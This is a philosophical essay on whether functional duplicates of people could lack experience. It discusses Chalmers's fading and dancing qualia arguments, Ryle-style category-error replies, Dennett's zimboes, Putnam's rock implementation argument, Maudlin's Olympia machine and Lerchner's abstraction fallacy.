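The argument also applies to Block's nation. A surgeon could replace the neurons with tiny people, or with normal-sized people with radios. The people could then take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of the states they were responsible for, until a single clerk did everything with pen and paper. If the organisation survives, Chalmers thinks the experience does too, although it would not be the clerk's.

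### A switch between two circuits

The fading qualia argument doesn't rule out Robot having *different* experiences, such as seeing blue where Chalmers sees red. The people between them might see purple, and they would still be right about how vivid it was and how many shades there were. Chalmers has a second argument for this case.

Suppose that the surgeon replaces the brain in ten equal stages and the patient's experience of an apple goes from red to blue. Ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to a change from red to blue, so at least one stage makes a difference big enough to notice. The surgeon builds the silicon circuit for that stage and installs it in the patient's head next to the neurons it would replace, with a switch between the two. The patient sees red when the switch points to the neurons and blue when it points to the chips, so his experience alternates between the two colours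 as someone flips it back and forth.

The patient notices nothing because both circuits send the same signals to the rest of the brain, so he thinks and acts as he would have without the switch. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that someone paying full attention to a red apple could fail to notice his experience of it change from red to blue. He thinks this is worse than Joe's case because the change is sudden and the patient is looking straight at it. The same switch could take a patient from vivid to faint experience, so the argument works against zombies too.

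Chalmers admits that his argument leaves tiny differences in experience possible. If a person saw dark red where her copy saw a very slightly darker red, ten unnoticeable steps might be enough to get from one to the other. He also admits that the stages can't be too large, because replacing half a brain at once might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare. Finally, the argument doesn't rule out that experience depends on a system's speed or its distant past, though he sees little reason to believe either.

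He adds that if experience depended on more than organisation, the colours we experience might be changing all the time. Molecules in the brain change constantly while neurons keep doing the same job, and natural selection would not have favoured keeping the colours steady. We doubt that this happens because we assume that we would notice. A biological theorist can reply that the relevant chemistry might stay fixed through all these small changes, but would have to say what that chemistry is.

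Chalmers says there would be no point in doing the experiment, because we know the patient would report no change. That seems right, but he also says the evidence would be hard to dispute, which seems wrong. Everyone predicts the same report, including people who think the colour would change, so the report can't favour either side.

### Why this supports only a law

Even if both arguments work, they don't show that zombies are incoherent. Chalmers says that the cases of Joe and the dancing colours are implausible but seem to make sense, and that an argument from implausibility can't prove a contradiction.

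The other reason would remain even if Joe *were* contradictory. The arguments would then show that if one system with a certain organisation has an experience, every system with that organisation has it. To conclude that Robot has experience, we would still need the premise that somebody with Robot's organisation does. Each of us knows this about himself, but not by pure reasoning. Joe has to begin as a conscious person, so a world where nobody had ever had any experience would contain no Joe, and the arguments would not rule it out.

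Chalmers therefore claims only that functional zombies can't exist under the actual laws. All three versions of computationalism agree on this, as the last entry in each cell of the table's functional row shows. He leaves open whether experience might also *be* a kind of organisation. But he thinks that if zombies are intelligible, then, given some assumptions about possibility, both the analytic and the identity versions are false. Mogensen notes that Chalmers's principle also allows that only systems made of neurons, glia (the brain's supporting cells) and the like are conscious, because perhaps nothing else could have the right organisation.

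### Does gradual replacement assume what it should prove?

Both arguments depend mainly on the idea that a rational person can't be badly wrong about her own experience. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, rejects this for the dancing colours. He thinks it is not at all absurd that introspection would miss a real change if the signal from the back of the brain to the front is exactly the same before and after the switch.

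The fading argument faces a similar problem. Robot says that it is having vivid experiences, and the argument starts from the supposition that we shouldn't believe it. If we could trust Robot's report, we wouldn't need to imagine the surgery. But Joe says the same things for the same functional reasons, so it is unclear why we should believe him. Chalmers would answer that Joe is conscious, and that conscious beings who reason normally are generally right about their experiences. But every conscious being that we know of has a brain made entirely of living cells, and someone who suspects that chips don't support experience will expect the rule to fail in exactly those brains that contain chips.

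Suppose instead that the surgeon replaces each neuron with a chip containing a small lookup table, then merges neighbouring tables until the head contains a single table. The patient behaves the same throughout. If fading experience behind unchanged reports is too implausible to accept, the final table must be conscious, and so must Block's machine. Chalmers can reply that merging the tables changes the organisation, so the patient's judgements fade along with his experience and he is not mistaken about it. This reply is fair, but it assumes that real judgement depends on organisation. Someone who thinks it depends on living cells can likewise say that Joe's judgements fade along with his experience.

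The arguments still have some force. Chalmers offers them as a way to compare the implausible consequences of rival views, and anyone who thinks that silicon would extinguish experience has to accept either that experience would vanish suddenly or that a person could be deeply wrong about his own headache. But the arguments give critics who already accept one of these consequences no reason to change their mind, and they support computationalism less than the vividness of the story suggests.

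The philosopher Rosa Cao doubts that the surgery is possible even in principle. According to Campero and colleagues, she thinks that what a neuron does depends on what it is made of. A replacement would have to respond to many chemicals, in ways that vary across its surface and with its history, and keep rebuilding its own connections. She thinks the laws of nature, as well as the limits of technology, may prevent this. Chalmers replies to such objections that if silicon can't do what neurons do, a silicon copy with our organisation can't exist and so is no counterexample to his principle. That is correct, but it makes the principle less interesting. Functional zombies made of silicon would be impossible under the actual laws simply because functional *duplicates* made of silicon would be impossible.

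### Biology and the strength of objections

Block and the neuroscientist Anil Seth both connect consciousness with biology, but their views have different consequences for zombies. According to the blog post *Does consciousness require biology?*, Block's 2026 paper "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?" distinguishes computational roles from the "subcomputational" biological processes that fill them, and argues that theorists have neglected the possibility that consciousness needs these processes. Someone might object that the processes are themselves computations at a finer scale. Block replies that at some finer scale we reach something that isn't a computation. On this view, a silicon system could play every computational role in the cook's brain and still feel nothing, which would make it a functional zombie under the actual laws of nature.

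Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, also ties consciousness to biology. Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, describes another of Seth's essays as a challenge to the idea that complex computation can give rise to consciousness. Campero and colleagues explain his reasoning: a living body has to keep regulating itself to stay alive, and Seth thinks this need runs through every level of its biology, so mind and material can't be separated the way software and hardware can. If so, it may be impossible to reproduce the cook's organisation in a different material. A silicon imitation would then differ from her in organisation as well as in experience, and would at most be an input-output zombie. Seth can therefore reject the usual computationalist picture without accepting functional zombies, which are harder to avoid on Block's view.

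Campero and colleagues (2025) sort fourteen objections to consciousness in digital computers by how much each would establish if it were correct, not by how likely it is to be correct. Five are degree 1, meaning that consciousness would depend on something instead of or as well as computation, but a digital system might still be conscious. Three are degree 2, meaning that a digital system would have serious difficulty getting the right structure. Six are degree 3, meaning that a digital system could never get that structure.

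One might expect the degree 3 objections to be the best news for believers in functional zombies, but the two things don't line up:

| Objection | Degree | What a digital imitation of the cook would be, if the objection is right |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness needs analogue processing | 3 | Not a functional zombie, because it lacks part of her organisation |
| Consciousness depends on physical causal structure (integrated information theory) | 3 | A functional zombie, if it carries out the same computation |
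| Biological complexity, including Seth's and Cao's views | 2 | Probably not a functional zombie, because it is not a full copy |
| Consciousness comes from being a self-producing living thing | 1 | A functional zombie, unless it is also alive in the relevant sense |
| The physical timing of the steps matters | 1 | A functional zombie if it runs at the wrong speed, unless timing counts as part of the organisation |

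The analogue objection would rule out digital consciousness, but a computationalist could accept it and say that the brain performs an analogue computation. The objection about living things leaves open the possibility of digital consciousness but contradicts computationalism, because it makes something other than computation necessary for consciousness. A person could therefore be sure that no digital computer will ever feel anything and still deny that functional zombies are possible.

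*From cacophony to hierarchy*, which Seth co-wrote in 2026, asks which level of organisation matters for experience: behaviour, computation, internal causal structure, the workings of a whole organism, or the organism's relation to its environment. It sets aside whether experience is identical with organisation or merely tied to it by a law. If computation is the level that matters, a copy of the cook's computation is enough for her experience. If the whole organism matters, something could match her computation exactly and still be a zombie because it lacked a metabolism. Neither answer follows from the meaning of "computation" or "experience", and so far every being that we are confident has experiences has had both the computation and a metabolism.

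## Is the idea of a zombie a category error?

Some philosophers want to dismiss zombies without first working out what experience depends on. They think the description of a zombie makes no sense because it treats feeling as the wrong kind of thing. The idea of such a *category mistake* comes from Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle imagined a foreigner who visits Oxford, sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields, laboratories and offices, and then asks where the university is. The visitor thinks the university is another institution like those he has seen, when it is just the way they all work together.

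A newcomer to cricket makes a similar mistake if he watches people bowl, bat and keep wicket, and then asks whose job it is to supply the team spirit. Team spirit is roughly how keenly the players do all their jobs, and a player who bowls keenly isn't doing a second job in addition to bowling.

Ryle attacked Descartes's picture of a person as a body with a mind inside it, which Ryle called the Ghost in the Machine. He accepted that mental processes such as doing long division and making a joke occur, but denied that they are a second set of processes alongside the bodily ones, similar in kind but made of different stuff. His test for whether two terms belong to the same category is whether "and" or "or" can sensibly join them. A shopper can say that she bought a left-hand glove and a right-hand glove, but not that she bought a left-hand glove, a right-hand glove and a pair of gloves.

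According to *Zapping the zombies*, Ryle is one of several philosophers whose arguments imply that zombies are inconceivable. Someone who imagines a zombie version of the cook removes her pain but keeps everything she does. If her pain is related to what she does as the university is related to its colleges, the pain isn't a separate thing that can be removed.

### Nonsense and contradiction

To show that zombies are a category error, someone has to show that "she does all the same things but feels nothing" is ill-formed. This is a stronger claim than that the sentence is false, or even that it could not have been true. Compare these:

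| Sentence | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| Oxford has no libraries. | It is false, but it could have been true. |
| Water contains no hydrogen. | It could not have been true, but reasoning alone can't show this. |
| The colleges work together exactly as a university does, but there is no university. | It contradicts itself. |
| My neighbour is the average taxpayer's cousin. | It is ill-formed, because the average taxpayer isn't a person who could have cousins. |

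One way to recognise an ill-formed sentence is to check whether its denial is also defective. Denying a false or contradictory sentence produces a true one, but "my neighbour is not the average taxpayer's cousin" is as defective as the sentence it denies if it is meant to describe her family. So if the zombie sentence is ill-formed, its denial, "anything that did all the same things would feel something", should be defective too. Analytic computationalists assert something very like this denial and think zombies are contradictory, so strictly speaking they shouldn't call them a category error.

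The first premise of the zombie argument is that the physical facts without the experience are ideally conceivable. This premise fails whether the description is contradictory or ill-formed, so a critic of zombies need only show a contradiction that reasoning alone would reveal. Ryle's own university example gives a contradiction, as the table shows.

The visitor to Oxford accepts the correction because somebody can tell him what a university consists of. The colleges admit students, the departments teach them, and the offices arrange the examinations and degrees. Once he understands this, he has nothing left to look for. Anyone who says that a believer in zombies is making the visitor's mistake needs to explain in the same way what feeling consists of.

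### Experience as something people do

Silverman (2017), in *Sensorimotor Theory and the Problems of Consciousness*, finds such an account in sensorimotor theory, which treats seeing as skilled engagement with one's surroundings. He agrees with Ryle's diagnosis and thinks experience is something people do, rather than something that happens in their brains.

According to Ryle, doing something carefully differs from doing it absent-mindedly in what we can explain and predict about the person, not in a hidden event that comes before the action. For example, a driver who is paying attention could tell you the colour of the car ahead, while one too deep in conversation to notice it could not. Silverman agrees with O'Regan that the attentive driver consciously sees the car because she is ready to think and talk about it, but he insists that this readiness belongs to the whole person and is not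 a matter of one part of the brain sending a representation to another. A completely paralysed patient has this readiness too, since she would speak if nothing prevented her.

On this view, the feeling is part of how the attentive driver drives. She couldn't lose it and still drive exactly as before, just as a team couldn't lose its keenness and still bowl keenly.

But the cricket example is less helpful than it looks. If "keenly" describes only how hard the players run and how closely they watch the ball, then keenness is clearly nothing extra, but a team of zombies would be just as keen. If it also means that the players care about winning, then caring may involve feeling, and a defender of zombies will say that the zombie team runs just as hard without feeling anything. Ryle's best examples are words such as "shrewd", "careful" and "witty", which plausibly describe how someone does things,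 but it is much less obvious that "hurts" does.

Silverman says that zombies are conceivable but not possible, so he doesn't claim that the idea of a zombie is ill-formed. Following the philosopher Erik Myin, he treats experience and bodily activity as one thing that we can consider from two perspectives. According to the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, if you hold your left hand in your right, you can feel the left hand as an object or as part of yourself, but never as both at once. We can't take both perspectives on our own activity at once either, so experience and activity seem to us to be two things, and someone might wrongly think that the activity could occur without the experience.

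Silverman then makes what he calls a logical point. He says that what it is like to be a creature is just its perceiving and thinking, described from its own point of view. Such a description of a rock would be empty, because a rock has no perceptions or thoughts. A zombie notices the hot pan and works out where to put it down, so its description would not be empty, and there must be something it is like to be the zombie. If this really is a point of logic, unlimited reasoning would reveal a contradiction in the idea of a zombie, so zombies would not be ideally conceivable. Silverman can accept this only if he means that zombies are conceivable only at first glance.

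Silverman expects the objection that his argument assumes what it should prove. He answers that he is offering a rival intuition, that a creature is conscious because we can describe its thinking from its own point of view, and not the other way round. But he concedes that we may not want to call everything we can describe this way conscious. Deciding which cases count partly means finding a useful definition, as it does when biologists decide whether viruses are alive. This concession weakens the argument considerably. A zombie perceives, thinks and talks, so it meets any definition that mentions only those things. But a defender of zombies can agree to call it conscious in that sense and still ask whether its hand hurts.

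### Health, life and what is left over

Dennett (1995), in *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, compares consciousness to health. He invents a doctrine called "health inessentialism", which says that although we need to be healthy to pole-vault, swim the English Channel or climb Everest, something unhealthy could in principle do each of these. The purpose of health then seems puzzling, but only if we think of health as an extra ingredient. Nobody can take away a person's health and leave every part of her body working as well as before. Someone who seems to imagine this is probably imagining the removal of a little health module.

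Dennett thinks people who imagine zombies make the same mistake, and he tries to show how much a zombie would have to keep. Owen Flanagan and Thomas Polger had asked why pain should hurt, when an unfelt alarm could make us pull the hand away just as well. Dennett answers that in creatures as complicated as people, other aims can overrule the alarm, as when the cook keeps hold of the boiling oil. The resulting struggle leaves memories, complaints, dread of the next time and perhaps a wish for revenge. He calls a zombie that has all of this, including beliefs about its own states, a "zimbo". A zombie that behaves as we do has to be a zimbo. When Dennett tried the idea on his students, they tended to imagine that zombies would pull their hands off hot stoves but wouldn't be upset by the memory.

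He therefore asks anyone who claims to have found a difference between people and zombies to check that it isn't just a difference between zimboes and simpler zombies, which might include moths. *Sniffing the Camembert* recommends a similar exercise for people convinced that smelling a cheese involves something more than its physical and functional side. They should try to subtract only that extra part and see whether the idea of a zombie holds up.

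Brian Tomasik argues on his website, Reducing Suffering, that a zombie is inconceivable for the same reason that nothing could have all the biological properties of life without being alive. Some people object that "consciousness" doesn't *mean* any set of functions. Tomasik replies that a child who learns the word "car" means a noisy thing with seat belts that takes her places, not an arrangement of atoms. But someone who knew how atoms behave could simulate different arrangements and find some that do what the child's car does. We can therefore reason from facts about atoms to facts about cars, even though the child's concept of a car doesn't include atoms.

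The example works because the child's concept was already about what a car does. Chalmers makes this point about life in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995). Vitalists introduced a vital spirit to explain functions such as reproduction, and could drop it once physical processes explained those functions. Experience is something we want to explain, rather than something introduced to explain anything else, so we can't discard it in the same way.

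Dennett, in *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, imagines a vitalist who tells molecular biologists that reproduction, development and growth are only the easy problems of life, and who would presumably add that life itself also needs explaining. Perhaps the only reason it seems obvious to us that life is a matter of functions is that we grew up after biologists had explained them. This is a fair warning against trusting the feeling that an explanation has left something out, but it doesn't show that the feeling is mistaken about experience, since people also have it when something really is missing. LaPorte (2008), in *Might Overcoming the Explanatory Gap Be Like Overcoming Vitalism?*, observes that the hope of closing the explanatory gap the way biologists overcame vitalism is common, but that its supporters often don't spell it out.

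"Her organs all work properly, but she isn't healthy" sounds wrong to most people who know the word, because they already roughly agree on what health is. "Her brain does everything that a brain in pain does, but nothing hurts" sounds false to some competent speakers and intelligible to others. Dennett may be right that the second group hasn't thought hard enough, but the health analogy can't establish that by itself, because the two groups disagree about whether hurting can be defined by its functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same objection to using functionalism as a premise against zombies, although it adds that any independent argument for functionalism also counts against them.

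Biologists can define "alive" to include or exclude viruses, and neither choice misses a fact. Tomasik accepts that consciousness is likewise partly "up to us to define", so there may be no further fact about whether a beetle with only some of the relevant functions feels anything. He could be right, but it is hard to believe that whether an injured beetle is in pain depends on how we decide to use a word.

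### Whether feeling is a datum

In a letter to the *Times Literary Supplement*, Stevan Harnad (2006) says arguments over whether zombies could exist miss the real problem, which is how and why *we* are not zombies. We know that we feel, but we have no explanation of why creatures that do what we do should feel anything. He expects we will never have one, because answering a "how" or "why" question means giving causes, and feelings could cause movements only if minds could move matter, which the evidence from physics contradicts.

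Harnad also denies that we can separate thinking from feeling. Most of us have never considered whether a mouse is bigger than a breadbox, although in a sense we have always known the answer. But when we consciously think it, he says, the thought feels like something, just as a tickle does. If so, Dennett can't assume that a zimbo's beliefs about its pain are the same as ours. They may lead to the same remarks, but thinking them wouldn't feel like anything.

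A critic of zombies can accept as given that people feel things. Replying to a similar objection, Tomasik says nobody denies that you have experiences, and the dispute is about what they are. This seems right. The cook knows for certain that her hand hurts, but not that the pain is something other than her brain's activity, so her certainty doesn't refute Ryle or Dennett.

Ryle's own test makes the strict charge of a category error harder to sustain. He held that joining terms from different categories with "and" or "or" produces an absurd sentence, such as "She came home in a flood of tears and a sedan-chair". At least in ordinary speech, terms for feeling and doing can be joined in both ways without absurdity. "She felt a sharp pain and let go of the pan" is an ordinary sentence. "Either he is in pain or he is only behaving as if he were" also makes sense, and football referees regularly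 have to decide which is true.

A follower of Ryle could answer that the referee's question makes sense because evidence could settle it, such as a wink at a teammate or a scan showing a broken ankle. Nothing could settle whether someone is a zombie, so perhaps that question is meaningless. But this argument relies on verificationism, the theory that a statement is meaningful only if somebody could check whether it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that our ability to talk about our own experiences is already a problem for verificationism, so using the theory against zombies begs the question. It makes a similar objection to Ludwig Wittgenstein's private language argument, which assumes that words have meaning only if other people can check how we use them. Without some theory of this kind, it is hard to show that the idea of a zombie makes no sense just because nobody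 could identify one.

### Explaining an experience and having one

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci finds a different category mistake in the belief that science leaves out what experiences are like. In Figs in Winter's *The Hard Problem is a category mistake* (2026), he describes someone who has read every book about cycling but falls over as soon as she gets on a bicycle. The books aren't missing anything, because explaining how to balance and balancing are different achievements, which Ryle called *knowing that* and *knowing how*. Similarly, a full chemical account of coffee doesn't smell of coffee. Someone who complains that neuroscience can describe seeing red but can't give you the experience is expecting something that no explanation provides.

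This is a good reply to people who think a theory is incomplete because reading it isn't like seeing red. It also helps with Frank Jackson's story of a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any. When she sees red, she seems to learn something, so Jackson once concluded that experience is not physical. That conclusion doesn't follow if she gains an acquaintance with red rather than a new fact.

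But someone can accept all of this and still find zombies conceivable. In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, Chalmers asks why the processes in our brains don't go on "in the dark", without any experience. Anyone who understands a seismologist's account of an earthquake can work out that the ground must have shaken. Chalmers thinks that nobody could work out from a complete account of the cook's brain that her hand hurts. Pigliucci's distinction doesn't help here, because Chalmers's complaint is that we can't deduce the pain from the account, not that the account fails to produce the pain.

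Pigliucci's first objection to zombies is different: conceivability is very weak evidence of possibility, since people could conceive of squaring the circle with compass and straightedge until Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that it can't be done. But Lindemann's proof shows that squaring the circle was never *ideally* conceivable, so it isn't a counterexample to the step Chalmers needs, from ideal conceivability to possibility.

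Tomasik quotes an earlier version of Pigliucci's idea and tries to extend it. He suggests that being acquainted with an experience is just *being* the system that has it, rather than observing that system from outside. Since nothing can fail to be itself, a duplicate of the cook can't lack what she has, and zombies are inconceivable. Tomasik worries that this may be a linguistic trick, with reason, since a stone can't fail to be itself either, but we don't conclude that there is something it is like to be a stone. He needs to add that having experience means being a system *that computes in the right way*, which is the functional definition again.

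### Which step each claim would block

If the claims above are true, they affect the zombie argument in different places.

| Claim | What follows about zombies | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| "The same doings without the feeling" is ill-formed | There is nothing to conceive of | Blocks the first premise |
| Experience consists of functions, as health and life do | They are contradictory | Blocks the first premise |
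| What it is like to be a creature is just its perceiving and thinking, described from its point of view | They are contradictory, if this is a point of logic | Blocks the first premise |
| Experience and bodily activity are one thing under two descriptions | They may be conceivable but are impossible | Blocks the step to possibility |
| Explaining an experience is different from having it | Nothing | Leaves both premises standing, but removes another reason for believing the conclusion |

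The first three claims also depend on what "doings" and "functions" cover. If they cover only outward responses, the claims imply that even Block's machine, which has every answer stored on tape, has feelings. If they also cover inner organisation, the machine can still be an input-output zombie.

Ryle's charge of a category error may also undermine physicalism. He thought it proper to say that there are minds and, "in another logical tone of voice", that there are bodies. He compared combining the two claims to announcing that three things are rising, namely the tide, hopes and the average age of death. He concluded that materialism and idealism, the view that everything is mental, both answer an improper question. If he was right, the zombie argument fails, but so does the physicalist's claim that experience is physical. A physicalist therefore does better to argue that zombies are contradictory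 or impossible than that they are nonsense.

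## Does the category-error reply hold for computational systems?

Ryle's followers can find a clearer example in computers than in Oxford, because engineers can say exactly what each part of a chip does. Suppose Ana is playing a video game. The computer's memory holds the number 40, her character's health. When an enemy hits the character, the chip subtracts 15 and a green bar on the screen gets shorter. Anyone who understood all this and then asked where the game was would make the Oxford visitor's mistake, because a running game isn't a further item alongside the chip, the memory and the screen.

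*Playing* a game takes a player as well as a chip. If Ana runs to the window mid-game, the chip goes on carrying out the same instructions for a few seconds, although nobody is playing. You could object on this basis that the game isn't just what the chip is doing, but this is a reason to include the chip's surroundings in the description. Playing also takes a player with a mind, so the better comparison for zombies is the game *running*, which depends only on the chip and what it is connected to.

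Because of this objection, the example also can't show that conceivability is a poor guide to possibility. It could do so only if the game were nothing more than the chip's activity. We can conceive of that activity without the game, but this is also possible, since a chip can do the same things while nobody is playing.

The reply works for the running game because we can deduce the game from the lower-level facts. "Health" in a game just means a number that drops when something hits the character, who dies when it reaches zero. With enough time, someone could trace the currents through the chip, find the part of the memory that behaves this way, and work out that the character has 25 points left. So it is a contradiction to say that the chip, the memory and the screen do all the same things but no game is running.

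Now suppose the computer simulates the cook's whole brain. The same patient person could work out that a simulated burn puts the simulation into a certain state, and that this state makes the simulated hand let go. Whether she could also work out that something hurts depends on whether "hurts" is like "health" in the game, a word for whatever plays a certain role. Game designers can decide that "health" means this, but nobody decided what "hurts" means, so a computationalist who uses the reply has to give a reason to think the word works the same way.

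### Machines that sort their own states

In *Virtual machines and consciousness* (2003), Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley try to give such a reason using virtual machines. A virtual machine is a machine made of software, such as a spreadsheet. Changing a figure in one cell changes the total in another, and this is a real causal connection, even though you would find no cells if you opened the computer. Sloman and Chrisley start from the tentative hypothesis that the word "consciousness" has no well-defined meaning but refers to aspects of information processing. They think we can find out which aspects by designing virtual machines that have various features of consciousness.

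A virtual machine might monitor its own states and learn, without any labels from outside, to sort them into kinds. A category formed this way would mean roughly "this kind of state in me" and would get its meaning from the machine's own history. Sloman and Chrisley call such concepts "causally indexical", a term from the philosopher John Campbell. Nobody else could fully share the concept, but a scientist could still explain it. Sloman's *What Kind of Virtual Machine Is Capable of Human Consciousness?* compares this to a bee's dance, because a biologist can describe in English what the bee communicates to other bees but cannot express it in English.

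Sloman and Chrisley also come close to alleging a category error. They think that asking whether your experience of red is the same as mine is like asking whether two places are the same when one person measures from a moving train and another from the platform. The question has no answer until someone chooses a frame of reference, and two people's private categories have no shared frame. The comparison works less well for Chalmers's patient, whose experience of an apple switches between red and blue, because he is one person with one history of sorting his states.

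Many philosophers who like functional explanations conclude that there are no qualia. Dennett, for example, argues that nothing in us is intrinsic, ineffable, private and immediately known in the way that qualia are supposed to be. In *Functionalism, Revisionism, and Qualia*, Chrisley and Sloman (2016) point out that getting from "nothing has these properties" to "qualia do not exist" takes a further step, which people rarely state or justify. People who thought that whales were fish were wrong about whales, but whales still existed. If "qualia" refers to the states that a system sorts with its private categories, qualia could likewise exist without being quite what philosophers took them to be.

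The computer scientist Drew McDermott gives a blunter account in *Mind and Mechanism* (2001). He thinks that having experiences *is* modelling oneself as having them. Suppose a robot sees a stick half in water. The stick looks bent through the robot's camera, but the robot pulls it out and finds that it is straight. To avoid such mistakes, the robot needs a model of itself that distinguishes how things are from how they look. The model leaves out how the camera and software produce a look, because the robot doesn't need those details. So when the robot consults the model about a red apple, it finds that the apple looks red, but not what looking red consists in.

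One objection is that this explains only why the robot believes it has experiences. A self-model can attribute experiences to a robot that has none, just as a map can show a lake that doesn't exist. In *Consciousness and Cognition*, Chalmers treats functionalism as central to "third-person" approaches to consciousness, which explain mental processes by analysing their causes. A critic can accept that such an analysis explains everything the robot judges about the apple and still ask whether the robot experiences red.

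McDermott could answer that the lake is a bad comparison. We can go and look for a lake, but with experience there is nothing to check beyond how things seem to the robot, and the self-model determines that. But "seem" is ambiguous here. It can mean that the robot judges the apple to look red, which a zombie would do too, or that the robot has an experience of red, in which case we still need a reason to think that the self-model provides one. We can deduce from the robot's programming that it will find its experiences simple and hard to describe, as we deduced that Ana's character had 25 points left. To conclude that it has experiences, we also need McDermott's claim that there is nothing more to having an experience, which a believer in zombies rejects.

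### What a rock computes

The game example also assumes that there is a fact about which program a chip is running. Putnam, who first proposed that mental states are computational, later doubted this. In the appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton.

The calm-or-wary machine shows how the trick works. If it starts calm and then meets two hot pans and then a cool one, its states over four minutes are calm, wary, wary and calm. During the same four minutes, a rock is warming in the sun.

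| Minute | Machine | Rock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calm | 10.1 degrees |
| 2 | Wary | 10.2 degrees |
| 3 | Wary | 10.3 degrees |
| 4 | Calm | 10.4 degrees |

We can now define "calm" for the rock as being at either 10.1 or 10.4 degrees, and "wary" as being at either 10.2 or 10.3. The rock then goes through the same states in the same order, and each state leads to the next by ordinary physical causes. Putnam thought this would work for any automaton, however large, because an object's complete physical state never exactly repeats itself. His proof was for automata without inputs or outputs. For automata with them, he concluded that anything with the right behaviour would also count as having the right inner organisation, so functionalism would collapse into behaviourism.

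If the right computation is enough for experience, and a rock carries out every computation, then the rock has every experience. Mark Bishop calls this consequence "Dancing with Pixies". In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) extend it to clouds, rivers and the economy. They take it as a reason to reject computationalism, since a theory that can't distinguish a person from a rock hasn't explained consciousness.

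The usual reply is that the mapping must also hold for inputs that don't occur. If the first pan had been cool, the machine would have stayed calm in the second minute. The rock would still have warmed to 10.2 degrees, which we defined as wary. So the rock doesn't implement the machine on Chalmers's definition.

This reply isn't quite enough, because we can define states however we like. According to Campero and colleagues, Putnam's kind of mapping can be extended to cover everything the automaton *would* do. Chalmers himself showed how in 1996, using an object that contains a clock and records every input. Each possible series of inputs leaves the object in a different physical state, so we can group its states to match the automaton's. The object then passes the test for inputs that never occur, although it only keeps time and records its inputs.

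Chalmers answered by using the automata whose states are lists. An object implements one of these only if each entry in the list corresponds to a separate part of the object, and the parts affect one another as the rules require. The diary doesn't meet these conditions because it has no separate parts that affect one another as the cook's neurons do. Ana's computer meets them because one region of its memory stores her character's health, another stores the enemy's position, and changing either has the right effect on the other. So there seems to be a fact about which game is running, as long as we can say what counts as a part without cheating in the way we did with the rock's temperatures.

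### Maudlin's machine

Requiring a system to have the right response to inputs that never occur creates its own difficulty, which the philosopher Tim Maudlin illustrated in 1989 with two machines made of water troughs. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) explains that he named them Klara and Olympia after characters in an E. T. A. Hoffmann story, where Olympia is an automaton.

Klara runs a program that is supposed to be enough for experience. Maudlin records every state Klara goes through on one input, then builds Olympia to replay the recording. Olympia's arm moves along a row of troughs, filling and emptying them in the recorded order. Olympia doesn't run Klara's program, because it would do the same thing whatever the input.

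To fix this, Maudlin attaches a copy of Klara to every step, already set to the state Klara was in at that point. If anything departed from the recording, the arm would stop and the copy for that step would take over, so Olympia would respond correctly to every input. On the recorded input, however, nothing departs from the recording, so none of the copies moves. Jamming all their gears would not affect anything that happens during the run.

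| | Copies free to move | Copies jammed |
|---|---|---|
| What happens on the recorded input | The arm moves along the troughs | The same |
| What would happen on a different input | A copy of Klara takes over | Olympia can't respond correctly |
| Does Olympia run the program? | Yes, if responding correctly is enough | No |

These three claims therefore can't all be true:

1. Running the right program is enough for experience.
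2. What a machine experiences during some period depends only on its physical activity in that period.
3. A machine that merely replays a recording has no experience.

By the first claim, Olympia has an experience when the copies are free to move. The activity is the same when they are jammed, so by the second claim Olympia has the experience then too. But with the copies jammed, Olympia is only replaying a recording.

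It is more natural for a computationalist to give up the second claim than the third, because if replaying a recording is enough for experience, it is hard to see why the program ever mattered. Giving up the second claim means saying that a machine's structure matters as well as its activity. *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) supports this with the example of a heap of electronic switches, tangled in wires, that carries out a computation in which each switch responds to its neighbours. Watching the switches turn on and off would tell you little about the computation, because you would need to know the wiring to tell which switches were neighbours.

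This is a good reason to think that *computation* depends on structure, but Maudlin's problem is about experience. It is strange to suppose that jamming a gear that wasn't going to move anyway could end an experience. The 2007 paper offers a partial answer. A machine that checks at every step whether it is still on course is doing more than replaying a recording, even if nothing would take over when the check failed. If Olympia's checking mechanism still works when the copies are jammed, perhaps the checking is enough and the jam makes no difference.

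*The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* reports a different objection from the philosopher Colin Klein. He thinks that Olympia is an "oracle machine", which looks up answers that another computation has already produced, and that experience probably doesn't depend on that sort of computation. This seems the best reply for anyone who cares about how a system computes. Klara is one set of troughs that affect each other over time, while the improved Olympia is a recording plus a warehouse of spare Klaras. They respond alike, but their parts are organised differently, so computationalism doesn't imply that Olympia feels anything when the copies are connected. However, the computationalist now has to say which differences in organisation matter to experience, and can't work that out from the machines' responses.

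### Describing a mind and having one

Computationalists have sometimes accused believers in zombies of a category error. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a similar accusation against computationalists. He starts from the standard definition of implementation and asks where the mapping from physical states to program states comes from. A transistor may settle near 5 volts by itself, but he thinks somebody has to treat a range of voltages as the single symbol "1". A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts has physical effects, but if both voltages count as the same symbol, the computation does not change.

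Lerchner calls whoever assigns the symbols a "mapmaker". He argues that only a being with experience can be one, because concepts such as "red" are formed by finding what many experiences have in common. On this view, saying that computation produces experience amounts to saying that a map produces the person who drew it. He compares a simulated brain to a computer simulation of photosynthesis, which can be perfectly accurate without making any glucose. Lerchner thinks an artificial system might be conscious, but because of what it physically is rather than because of its program.

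If Lerchner is right, "this computation is in pain" is mistaken in much the same way as "the contour lines carry the river downhill". The idea of a functional zombie would also face a problem, because whether something shared the cook's computational organisation would depend on who was describing it. The idea of a physical zombie would be unaffected, since Lerchner's argument doesn't make atoms depend on a mapmaker.

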